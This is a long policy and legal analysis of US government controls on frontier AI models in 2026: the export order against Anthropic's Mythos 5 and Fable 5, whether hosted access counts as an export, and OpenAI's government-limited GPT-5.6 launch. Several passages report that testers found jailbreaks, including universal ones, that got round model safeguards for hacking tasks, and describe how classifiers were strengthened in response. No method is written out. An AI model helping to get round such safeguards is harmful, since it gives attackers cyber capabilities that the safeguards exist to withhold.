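The talks then moved forward with Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, meeting Lutnick and other senior officials while Amodei stayed in the background. People familiar with the talks said the change reduced the friction, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

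On 26 June Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. Their foreign employees could use it, and so could Anthropic's, which removed the main obstacle to running the model for a limited group. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, so many of the roughly 200 Glasswing members, including the foreign ones, were still waiting for access. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and he kept the controls on Fable 5. The government was willing to bring back the version with fewer safeguards first because it could choose who used it.

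On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He wrote that BIS had evaluated the models' current risk of diversion, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day.

The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained while working with the government. It blocks the method in Amazon's report over 99% of the time, by the company's count, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* noted that security professionals had already complained that the old filters blocked routine defensive work.

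The new classifier probably did not make anyone much safer. When it blocks a request, the slightly weaker Opus 4.8 handles it instead, and Anthropic's own tests showed that Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. The classifier has some value if the bypass could have led to something worse, which Anthropic's published account does not fully rule out. Otherwise, programmers face more false alarms with little gain in safety.

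*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed three conditions Anthropic had agreed to: looking for security risks and dealing with them, working with the government on procedures for Mythos, Fable and future models, and reporting malicious activity. Lutnick added that Commerce could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises.

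Anthropic published a longer account of what it had agreed to do. When a model significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, the company will give government testers expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, and its engineers will work alongside them. It will tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and let them test the fixes. It will also provide computing power for joint research and help develop a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers. Separately, it began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

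For nearly two years, Anthropic had already been doing some of what it promised, so the promises partly formalised existing practice. Bove (2026) observed in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the return of both models largely restored the situation before the order. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, welcomed the outcome but criticised the "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" behind it.

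The government also kept some influence over who could use Mythos 5. On the day the licence requirement ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with officials on restoring the model to the rest of its American and foreign partners.

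## Whether export law reaches the use of a hosted model

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order of 12 June treated a foreigner's use of Fable 5 as an export, even when the user and the server were both in the United States. Commerce had never taken that position on an AI model, and for years it had told cloud companies nearly the opposite. Anthropic and the government settled before any court could rule on it.

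### How an "is informed" letter works

The Export Control Reform Act became law in 2018 as part of a defence authorisation act. It directs the president to control exports, and also certain activities by Americans that help foreign weapons programmes or military intelligence services, according to *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS carries out the Act through the Export Administration Regulations.

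Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, almost everything in the United States is "subject to" the regulations, as are American-made items abroad. This gives BIS jurisdiction, but an exporter needs a licence only if a further rule requires one. Many of those rules depend on what the item is, and BIS keeps a control list of sensitive items for that purpose. Others depend on who will use the item and for what, so they can apply to a product that is not on any list.

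An "is informed" letter relies on the rules about users and uses. These rules normally apply when the exporter knows that an item is going to a forbidden user. With a letter, they apply regardless of what the exporter knows, because BIS has identified the risk itself.

BIS does not publish the letters. Ignoring one risks prosecution, because wilfully violating an order under the Act is a crime, according to a Department of Justice filing in another case.

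Commerce has fairly regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the letters typically required a licence for dealings with particular customers who might be involved in weapons of mass destruction, and that public restrictions often followed. Nobody doubted that shipping a chip to China was an export, and the letters applied to a limited set of buyers.

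Lutnick's letter had no such limit. According to the text published by News Times, it required a licence to send the models to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The law defines a foreign person as anyone other than a US citizen, a permanent resident or a member of certain protected groups, and the term also covers companies incorporated abroad. If Fable 5 had stayed online, a French engineer with a green card could have kept using it, but her colleague on a work visa could not.

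### Military intelligence and emerging technology

One of the two legal provisions Lutnick cited was section 744.22 of the regulations, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It lets the bureau require a licence for "specific exports" that carry an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or a few countries under heavier embargo, such as Iran and North Korea.

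The section is also limited to risks involving a "military-intelligence end user" or a "military-intelligence end use". A military-intelligence end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. Civilian spy agencies come under a different section. A military-intelligence end use means developing, making, running or maintaining certain military items in support of such an organisation.

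An order against users in those countries would have fitted section 744.22 reasonably well. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave a factual basis to fears about foreign military intelligence. But Lutnick's order also covered users elsewhere, such as a hospital in Toronto. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner.

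Commerce could defend the breadth of the order by pointing to the word "diversion" in the section. Anthropic could not reliably tell who its users were, so a GRU officer might have signed up as a Frenchman, and no foreign account was certainly safe. But this argument would apply to almost any useful online service, which would leave the list of countries with no purpose. Under Section 744.22, BIS must also review applications with a presumption of denial, which makes sense for the GRU but would have been strange for the Toronto hospital.

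The other provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the 2018 Act and allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It suits a worldwide order better, and a frontier model is an obvious candidate for an emerging technology.

The difficulty with section 4817 is that it requires an interagency and public-notice process before Commerce identifies a technology under it. In the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), one of the House members' twelve questions to Lutnick was whether Commerce had gone through that process. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the lack of an interagency review by saying that "is informed" letters do not necessarily go through the same process as licences. That may be a good answer for section 744.22, but it does not explain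 why Commerce could skip the steps in section 4817.

Even if Commerce had met both requirements, these provisions would have let it control only exports, and they do not make the use of a hosted model an export.

### A prompt from Boston

Suppose a French engineer in Boston on a work visa asks Fable 5, running on a server in Virginia, to find a bug in her company's payroll program. The model returns two paragraphs and a corrected line of code. Has Anthropic exported anything to France?

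Nothing has been shipped or transmitted out of the United States, so this is not an ordinary export. Commerce has to rely on the deemed-export rule, which covers the release of "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The technology or code is released when that person inspects something that reveals it or receives it in a spoken or written exchange.

She has not received the weights, which stayed in Virginia, or seen the source code of the software that runs the model. The answer about her payroll program does not tell her how Anthropic designed or trained the model. In the preamble to a rule on these definitions, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) wrote that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal anything. This counts against the argument that her access to the model is enough. The most detailed legal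 analysis of the order, the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, concludes that treating her exchange with the model as a release is "a considerable stretch".

It is also unclear what "technology" she is supposed to have received. In the 2018 Act, the word means information necessary for the development, production or use of another item. A blueprint for a missile engine qualifies because people need it to build the engine. Lutnick did not identify any item for which Fable 5 is necessary. The regulations' definition of technology does mention "models", but Mayer Brown traces that wording to at least 1996, so it can hardly refer to chatbots.

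Rozenshtein raised the possibility that the model's answer is itself the export, and this is the government's most promising theory. If the engineer asks instead for a working attack on a power station's controls, the reply might be information needed to develop or use a hacking tool covered by the regulations. She would certainly have received it, since it is on her screen. Any attack program in the reply might also count as controlled source code.

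But this theory requires looking at what each answer contains. The corrected line of payroll code is not controlled technology on any sensible reading, and the same is true of nearly all chatbot answers. Lutnick's letter restricted the models rather than a category of answers. To justify it on this theory, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, so the only safe course was to cut off everyone who might receive one. Rozenshtein notes that the two sides disagreed about that. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that a user has at most potential access to an answer the model has not yet written, and BIS itself says potential access is not enough.

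If the engineer flies home to Lyon and sends the same prompt, the answer now crosses the border, but the model still does not. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes what goes abroad as access to a capability, while the technology stays where it was. Commerce would still have to show that the answer was controlled, or that access alone is an export.

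A provision on software keys that BIS added in December 2024 gives some support for applying export law to the use of a hosted model. If a program needs an export licence, so does a key that lets a customer use it. A login to Fable 5 similarly lets a customer use the model, but the comparison is imperfect because a software key normally unlocks a copy that the customer has, while a login only lets her send questions to a copy that Anthropic keeps.

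The case changes most if she is an Anthropic employee in San Francisco who can open the weights. She then has what makes the model work, which is probably a release of technology, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. Rozenshtein also thinks export law fits the weights best, but warns that controlling them could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

Even showing model weights to Anthropic's French employee in San Francisco may not count as an export. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs and people cannot readily read, and a court might treat weights as object code because they are similar in that respect. Sending the weights to Paris would still be an export.

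### Copying, speed and deference

Commerce might answer that access to a model gives users a way to take its technology. In distillation, a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has repeatedly warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek copy its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can reproduce much of what a model does, using the model is not clearly separate from obtaining its technology.

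Distillation is a real concern, but the deemed-export rule excludes object code even though engineers can sometimes, with a lot of effort, work backwards from it to source code. The Harvard Law Review essay asks why laborious copying should count for more when the product is an AI model. Distillation also takes a great many prompts, so the risk might justify limits on heavy or suspicious use, but it is a poor reason to stop an engineer from using the model to fix her payroll program.

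A second argument is that Congress may have given Commerce more power than the regulations use. BIS says in the regulations' opening section that they show how far it has exercised its authority, not how far that authority extends. Commerce could therefore argue that an interim control under the 2018 Act may reach hosted access even if the existing definitions do not. But Lutnick wrote his letter in the regulations' terms (exports, reexports and deemed exports) and did not indicate that he meant to go beyond their definitions.

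BIS's past advice on cloud services makes the broader reading harder to accept. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it advised that using software remotely is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown reports that companies have widely relied on these opinions and that the opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026. BIS also said in 2016 that, with a few exceptions, its regulations "do not control services as such". BIS can change its position, but it is awkward to do so abruptly in a private letter that threatens criminal penalties.

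Critics also point to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill the House passed in January 2026 that would extend export controls to remote access. They argue that the bill would be unnecessary if Commerce already had this power. The bill is some evidence for their view but not decisive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt, and the House's view in 2026 doesn't establish what Congress meant in 2018.

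The need for speed justifies using a letter better than it justifies what the letter contained. If officials sincerely believed that anyone could turn Fable 5 into a hacking tool, they could not have waited months for a public rule. However, urgency does not change the meaning of "export", and a letter limited to the listed countries would have taken effect just as fast.

Judges are reluctant to second-guess the executive on national security, and any appeal from a federal trial court in Washington goes to the D.C. Circuit, which deferred to the secretary of war in the Pentagon case. A court might likewise defer to Lutnick on whether Fable 5 was dangerous. But whether a chat session is an export depends on what the law's words mean, and judges are more used to deciding that for themselves. Still, the D.C. Circuit majority also read the procurement statute broadly, so Commerce would have had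 a reasonable chance there.

### Published information and free speech

The regulations do not cover software or technology that a company has "published", and offering it by subscription to anyone who wants to buy it counts as publishing. The Harvard Law Review essay says Anthropic could plausibly rely on this exclusion, since the public could subscribe to Fable 5.

The argument for applying the exception to the model itself seems weak. Subscribers could buy answers, but they could not obtain the model or pass it on, and Anthropic guarded the weights closely. The exception also requires that people be free to spread the material further. The argument fails for Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use. It is stronger for individual answers, because a reply that only repeats a public report about a software flaw contains nothing that export law controls.

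A free speech challenge is harder to assess. The exception for published material partly reflects the First Amendment, and the encryption cases of the 1990s show that courts may protect code as speech. A user could argue that the government was stopping her from receiving information. The government would reply that it was restricting a tool that can break into computers, regardless of the text it produces. Both descriptions fit Fable 5, and no court has decided which matters more for a hosted model.

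### Other laws Commerce might have used

Commerce once had a rule written for AI models, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days in January 2025. The rule added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the control list under the number 4E091. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, it did not cover models whose weights anyone could download, or closed models weaker than the best of those. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could export controlled weights without a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo. The "E" in 4E091 is the control list's code for technology, so the rule would have largely settled whether weights are technology or object code.

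The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, which it said would have stifled American innovation. Kessler told enforcement officials to ignore it, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. But Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) found that Commerce had still not formally repealed it, and the regulations in force in April 2026 still contained a provision on model weights. Commerce was still declining to enforce that provision in June 2026, when it was enforcing a restriction on access that appeared in no rule. Even if enforced, the provision would not have covered the engineer in Boston, because she never handles the weights.

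Commerce could also have put the models on the control list temporarily under 0Y521, a category for items whose permanent treatment BIS is still deciding. Mayer Brown suggests using it to publish the technical threshold that worries the government. Every developer would then know the threshold, and the rule would apply to OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic. The rule would still cover only exports, so whether it reached hosted access would remain in dispute.

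One part of export law does not depend on that argument. Since 2021 the regulations have restricted Americans' support for foreign military intelligence, whether or not they export anything. The government could have used this rule to bar Anthropic from serving the GRU or its Chinese counterpart, which was the danger Lutnick named. The rule would not have justified cutting off the rest of the world, and it would have been hard to apply to customers who hide their identity.

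Sanctions law applies to services more directly than export law does. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia, which are based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, already cover certain cloud-based services. The president could perhaps have relied on Executive Order 13873, which declared an emergency over foreign adversaries exploiting weaknesses in American information technology.

According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the emergency-powers statute is an even weaker basis than export law. Its exemption for "informational materials" might cover a model's answers. Executive Order 13873 is about technology coming into the United States, and it requires officials to determine which countries or persons are adversaries. The Treasury's sanctions office has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter, which let Lutnick act in an afternoon.

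### Legion's lawsuit

The only challenge to reach a court came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada. It sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. The company asked a judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026).

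Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, and that the order exceeded both the 2018 Act and the emergency-powers statute (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). Lutnick had not cited the emergency-powers statute, but including it allowed Legion to argue that the model and its answers were exempt as informational materials. Legion's main point, the one about Boston, was that using a model through the cloud does not release the technology behind it.

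Legion's case against the government ended without a judgment on this question. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

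Lutnick kept to his theory when he eased the order. His letter of 26 June said that "deemed exports" of Mythos 5 to approved users no longer needed a licence, which implies that they had needed one before. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by two of Legion's lawyers, points out that Lutnick's final letter set no criteria for reimposing the controls and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

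It is still unsettled whether hosted access is an export, whether section 744.22 can support a worldwide ban, and whether Commerce may use the emerging-technology statute without the consultation that statute requires. If access is an export, Anthropic's customers could be exporters too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses that they might need to control any internal tool that passes a foreign employee's or contractor's request to a restricted model. Mayer Brown thought the same reasoning could extend to other AI products sold through the cloud, particularly security tools, though it also saw a narrower reading that would cover only models with dangerous hacking abilities.

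A court may not rule on these questions soon. A developer that ignored a letter to test the theory would risk prosecution, so it would probably comply within hours and then negotiate, as Anthropic did. If Commerce again withdraws its letter after two or three weeks, the next lawsuit could end the way Legion's did.

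## GPT-5.6: a launch limited at the government's request

Two weeks after Lutnick's order against Anthropic, the Trump administration asked OpenAI, without ordering it, to limit the launch of a new model, GPT-5.6. For 13 days, only customers the government had approved could use the model. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

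### A month of briefings, then a request

GPT-5.6 comes in three versions: Sol is the strongest, Terra is cheaper, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI spent about a month showing the model to officials before launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had meetings at the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. The company was therefore already cooperating when the government forced Anthropic's models offline. Altman also lobbied members of Congress from both parties against requiring government approval for new models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman meets with lawmakers* (2026).

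OpenAI knew it might have to stagger the launch, but it did not expect officials to approve each customer or to limit the first group to about 20 customers.

The request came from two White House offices, ONCD and OSTP, which cannot give a company orders. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Altman told his staff about the limited release on Wednesday 24 June, and The Information first reported it the next day.

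Lutnick also spoke to Altman that Wednesday. Axios reports that he wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. Tom's Hardware describes a blunter call, in which Lutnick warned Altman not to release GPT-5.6 to the public without approval, even though OpenAI had already agreed to the delay. Lutnick had signed the order against Anthropic only 12 days earlier, so Altman already had an example of what might happen if OpenAI ignored the warning.

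### A list and some feedback

The preview began on Friday 26 June. OpenAI's executives could not explain how the White House approved customers. According to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, they told reporters that the company sent the government a list of names and got feedback on it.

OpenAI described this arrangement differently to its staff and to the public. Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026), mentions only trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that OpenAI kept officials informed. The memo is probably more accurate, since the executives confirmed that officials responded to the names.

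According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, OpenAI did not disclose the names or types of the roughly 20 organisations. Neither the selection criteria nor the office that made the decisions has been made public, and it is not known whether that office turned anyone down. A business that missed the preview could not tell whether OpenAI had left it off the list or an official had removed it. Anthropic also kept most of its new Glasswing members secret, but it did explain how it chose them.

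### How good GPT-5.6 is at hacking

OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into levels under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A model is "High" in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automatically finding and exploiting useful flaws. It is "Critical" if it can build working attacks on many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three versions High but not Critical. The preview edition of the card gave the same ratings, so the extra testing did not change them.

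OpenAI tested Sol for Critical ability by having it search for flaws in widely used, well-defended software, including web browsers, in campaigns lasting several days. Sol found promising flaws and built parts of an attack, but never completed one.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the announcement of the general release, compares the three versions with GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. OpenAI ran these tests with reduced safeguards:

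| Test (percentage score) | Sol | Terra | Luna | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacks on known browser flaws) | 73.5 | 52.9 | 33.2 | 47.9 |
| SEC-Bench Pro (finding browser flaws) | 71.2 | 57.7 | 48.9 | 45.8 |
| Hacking puzzles | 96.7 | 91.8 | 85.2 | 88.1 |

On ExploitBench, Sol came very close to Mythos Preview's score of 74.2%. OpenAI's scores are higher than CAISI's for the same models, perhaps because OpenAI pools a model's progress over five attempts at each flaw. Concern about hacking explains the restriction on Sol, but it doesn't explain why the restriction also covered Luna, a cheap model that did worse on two of the three tests than GPT-5.5, which anyone could already buy.

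Outside testers disagreed about how big an advance Sol was. UK AISI found that it took over the simulated company network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two for GPT-5.5 and six for the newer version of Mythos Preview. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, rated Sol equal to GPT-5.5 or slightly better. On Irregular's hardest test, which requires finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current products, Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges. Sol may have improved more at exploiting flaws that somebody has already found or planted than at finding new ones.

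"Mythos-like" was therefore a fair description of some of Sol's abilities, and the request was at least consistent with the threshold officials had applied to Fable 5. Later evidence also supports some caution. In August, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6-Cyber, which its researchers used to find two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's engine that an attacker could combine to escape the browser's protections, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). This doesn't contradict Sol's rating, because the Critical level is about what a model can do without people, but attackers can direct a model too.

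### What the extra testing added

CAISI tested the model during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions, a source told Axios. Altman told CNBC (2026) that when government testers found something, OpenAI either fixed it or argued that the behaviour was good. He said the company "made many changes" and called the government's technical ability impressive.

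Altman did not identify any of the changes, and the system card contains no findings from CAISI. He also had a reason to be polite about officials who would review his next model. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the government's testing led to fixes for serious problems or trivial ones.

The British results are public. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours, and the jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. By launch, OpenAI had worked to block the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI reported, but the institute expected to find more like them.

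No tester had found a universal jailbreak in Fable 5 before its launch, so in that respect its record was better than GPT-5.6's. Yet the government forced Fable 5 offline over a narrow jailbreak, then raised no public objection to GPT-5.6. The two records are not directly comparable, because UK AISI had only a brief period with Fable 5, while OpenAI gave the institute access that real attackers don't have. It could read the reasoning of the system that monitors GPT-5.6 conversations and see in real time what the filters had flagged. Still, if officials applied the same standard to both models, they have not explained what it was.

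Much of OpenAI's other testing would have happened anyway. Four private companies began attacking the safeguards on 3 June. OpenAI also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used over 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time, a figure it had already reported on the first day of the preview. With the best jailbreak from this search, the model solved 10% of a set of hacking tasks at first and none after OpenAI strengthened its defences.

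The delay added two weeks of human testing and feedback from the preview customers, and may also have made the safeguards stricter. In July OpenAI reported that Sol's safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as those of earlier models, a figure it had not included in its June announcement. The company admitted that this would also hinder innocent users, and let them easily retry blocked requests on a weaker model.

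### Whether anyone gave permission

On Tuesday 7 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. A White House official disputed this, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official pointed out that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on Thursday. It too said it had received a green light from US government leadership, according to Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*

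The White House official's statement was correct about the law, since OpenAI was free to launch on 26 June. But it is hard to believe as a description of events, because officials had responded to a list of customers name by name, and the commerce secretary had wanted agencies to approve the model. If OpenAI alone had decided the scope of the release, it would not have limited it to 20 customers.

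The administration and OpenAI both had reasons to choose their words carefully. If the administration acknowledged granting permission, it would be admitting to the licensing system that its own order disclaims. OpenAI wanted to stay on good terms with officials while making clear to frustrated customers that the delay was not its idea. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company described its participation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But OpenAI also wrote that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems.

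Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made a similar point in Fortune, arguing that since Mythos the United States has had an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. An informal regime is also harder to challenge. Legion could sue over Lutnick's order, but a company that wanted GPT-5.6 in June had no government order to sue over, because OpenAI itself had decided not to sell the model yet.

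### Why OpenAI agreed

The obvious explanation for OpenAI's agreement is that it feared an order like the one against Anthropic. A rough calculation suggests how likely such an order had to seem. OpenAI's delay lasted 13 days, and Fable 5 was offline for about 18. If a day of delay and a day of shutdown did OpenAI equal harm, and if complying removed the risk of an order, then agreeing made sense only if OpenAI put that risk above about 72% (13/18). But a forced shutdown is much worse per day than a late launch, because customers have started to rely on the model, nobody knows when it will return, and the order carries a threat of prosecution. If a day of shutdown does three times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 24%. After 12 June, a sensible executive could easily have put the risk above that.

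OpenAI also expected the delay to be short, which made the request easier to accept. Altman told staff that the limited preview was the fastest way to a wide release, and hoped it would take a couple of weeks. According to OpenAI, the government had expressed support for a broad launch unless the extra testing raised concerns.

OpenAI also had a longer-term interest in cooperating, because the administration was still writing the rules for its voluntary reviews and the company wanted to help shape them. Altman had just argued in Congress that mandatory approval was a bad idea, and a public refusal would have given his opponents their best argument. But cooperation also sets a precedent. When the government reviewed a later model, Altman told Axios that the process was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it" (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026).

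Some reports raised another possible motive, a proposal that the government take a 5% stake in OpenAI. Quartz wrote that Altman had confirmed continuing talks about equity, but CNBC's transcript does not show him doing so. He said the reports contained "a lot of inaccuracies" and that any stake would be "completely separate" from regulation. There is no public evidence that the proposed stake was linked to the limited launch.

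OpenAI may also have partly agreed with the government. It was still getting reports of universal jailbreaks, and Altman told CNBC that a company with powerful models needs to be confident in its safety claims. The company's cooperation before 12 June suggests that it would have accepted some kind of staggered launch anyway. The order against Anthropic better explains why OpenAI accepted a launch much stricter than it had expected.

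### Who gained and who lost

Most of OpenAI's customers lost little, because GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. The clearest loss was probably money, since OpenAI described Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price, and a business that would have switched paid about double for two more weeks. Some early testers also lost access to the model they had been using. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quotes one of them, the chief executive of a chatbot company, who wrote that he "quickly started to go insane without it".

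It is less clear whether the limited launch helped or harmed security teams overall. OpenAI argued that Sol was better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks, so defenders would benefit most from early access. But the jailbreaks that UK AISI found worked for long hacking tasks, and the preview gave OpenAI a chance to block them before criminals could use them at launch.

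Anthropic gained the most among competitors. Its Fable 5 came back on 1 July, eight days before Sol went on general sale. Sol scored 58.9 and Fable 5 scored 59.9 on a broad index of ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but Fable 5's estimated cost per task was roughly twice as high. For those eight days Anthropic could sell the best public model without a nearly equal and much cheaper rival. Meta and SpaceXAI also released updated models in the week of OpenAI's launch, when they might otherwise have been two weeks behind it. The request also helped Anthropic by showing that it was no longer the only company the government was restricting.

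Foreign customers were in a weaker position than American ones, although they did not wait much longer for the model. OpenAI planned to add some international partners in the second week, and by 8 July it was expanding the preview globally, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request*. The general release the next day was worldwide, so a German company that missed the preview got the model at about the same time as most American companies.

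But the American company could at least complain to its senator. ITdaily's *US hinders global rollout of OpenAI’s GPT 5.6, IPO also potentially delayed* objected that the rest of the world now gets advanced models only if the Trump administration allows it. Foreigners could read the legal order that singled them out over Fable 5, but a foreign customer could not know whether nationality counted against it with GPT-5.6, because OpenAI itself did not know how officials decided.

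## The US review framework of 2026 and its unpublished rules

When officials asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, they were still writing the rules for such requests. President Trump had called for those rules on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to show the government their most capable models before release. The administration finished the resulting framework at the end of July and refused to publish it.

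### From drug approval to a 30-day review

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos prompted the White House to consider a formal review. Around the end of April, officials told executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about plans that included government review of new models, according to a New York Times story summarised in Bloomberg's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026). Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quotes Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, as saying on 6 May that companies should release potentially risky models after "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". This was a much stricter standard, since the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a new medicine off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective. A similar rule for AI would almost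 certainly have needed an act of Congress.

The draft order that the White House showed companies on 19 May was much milder. Its text, quoted in Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), made the review voluntary and set 90 days as the maximum, although SiliconANGLE (2026) described it as calling on developers to submit certain models at least 90 days before release. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

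The length of the review matters for the testers as well as the companies. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, said that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, if every review ran the full period, the testers would be examining about six models at once with a 90-day limit and two with a 30-day limit.

The White House invited the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to an Oval Office ceremony on 21 May, but called it off about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks had phoned the president that morning without telling other officials. Sacks reportedly passed on a worry in the industry that a voluntary review could become a licensing system and slow American companies down. According to a Politico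 report cited by SiliconANGLE, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also opposed the order, while OpenAI supported it.

Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Some of the people who spoke to Nextgov gave another reason for the postponement, that several chief executives could not attend (Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026)). Trump's objections probably mattered more, because the White House also changed the text, which a scheduling problem would not explain.

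Some of Trump's supporters wanted a stricter order. According to Gizmodo, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had urged him to sign the order and go further by making tests of advanced models mandatory.

Frazier and Rozenshtein, writing on 26 May, thought the draft was about as modest as a serious government response could be. They accepted that it would delay companies that took part and could let officials favor particular companies when choosing trusted partners. But they argued that without it, the government would get access through back channels on terms set case by case, and would improvise under pressure when a dangerous model appeared. Seventeen days after they wrote this, the government forced Fable 5 offline in an afternoon. Trump had signed the order by then, but the agencies had had only ten days to work on the process it described.

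He signed it on 2 June without a ceremony, Fortune (2026) reported. The White House had cut the maximum period of government access from 90 days to 30 and added the commerce secretary to the officials the drafters had to consult. Sacks praised the new version, writing that it was no "FDA for AI" because it expressly forbade new licensing, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026).

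### The procedure in the order

The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to create a test of hacking ability and design the voluntary framework. The text issued by the White House sets out the following steps:

| Step | Who acts | What the developer can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Write a classified benchmark and set a threshold | The three agencies, after consulting others | Nothing |
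| Designate a "covered frontier model" | The director of the NSA | Whether to ask about an unreleased model |
| Give the government access for up to 30 days | The developer | Whether to do so, and for how long |
| Choose trusted partners for early access | The developer and the government together | Whether to take part |
| Release the model to the public | The developer | Whether and when |

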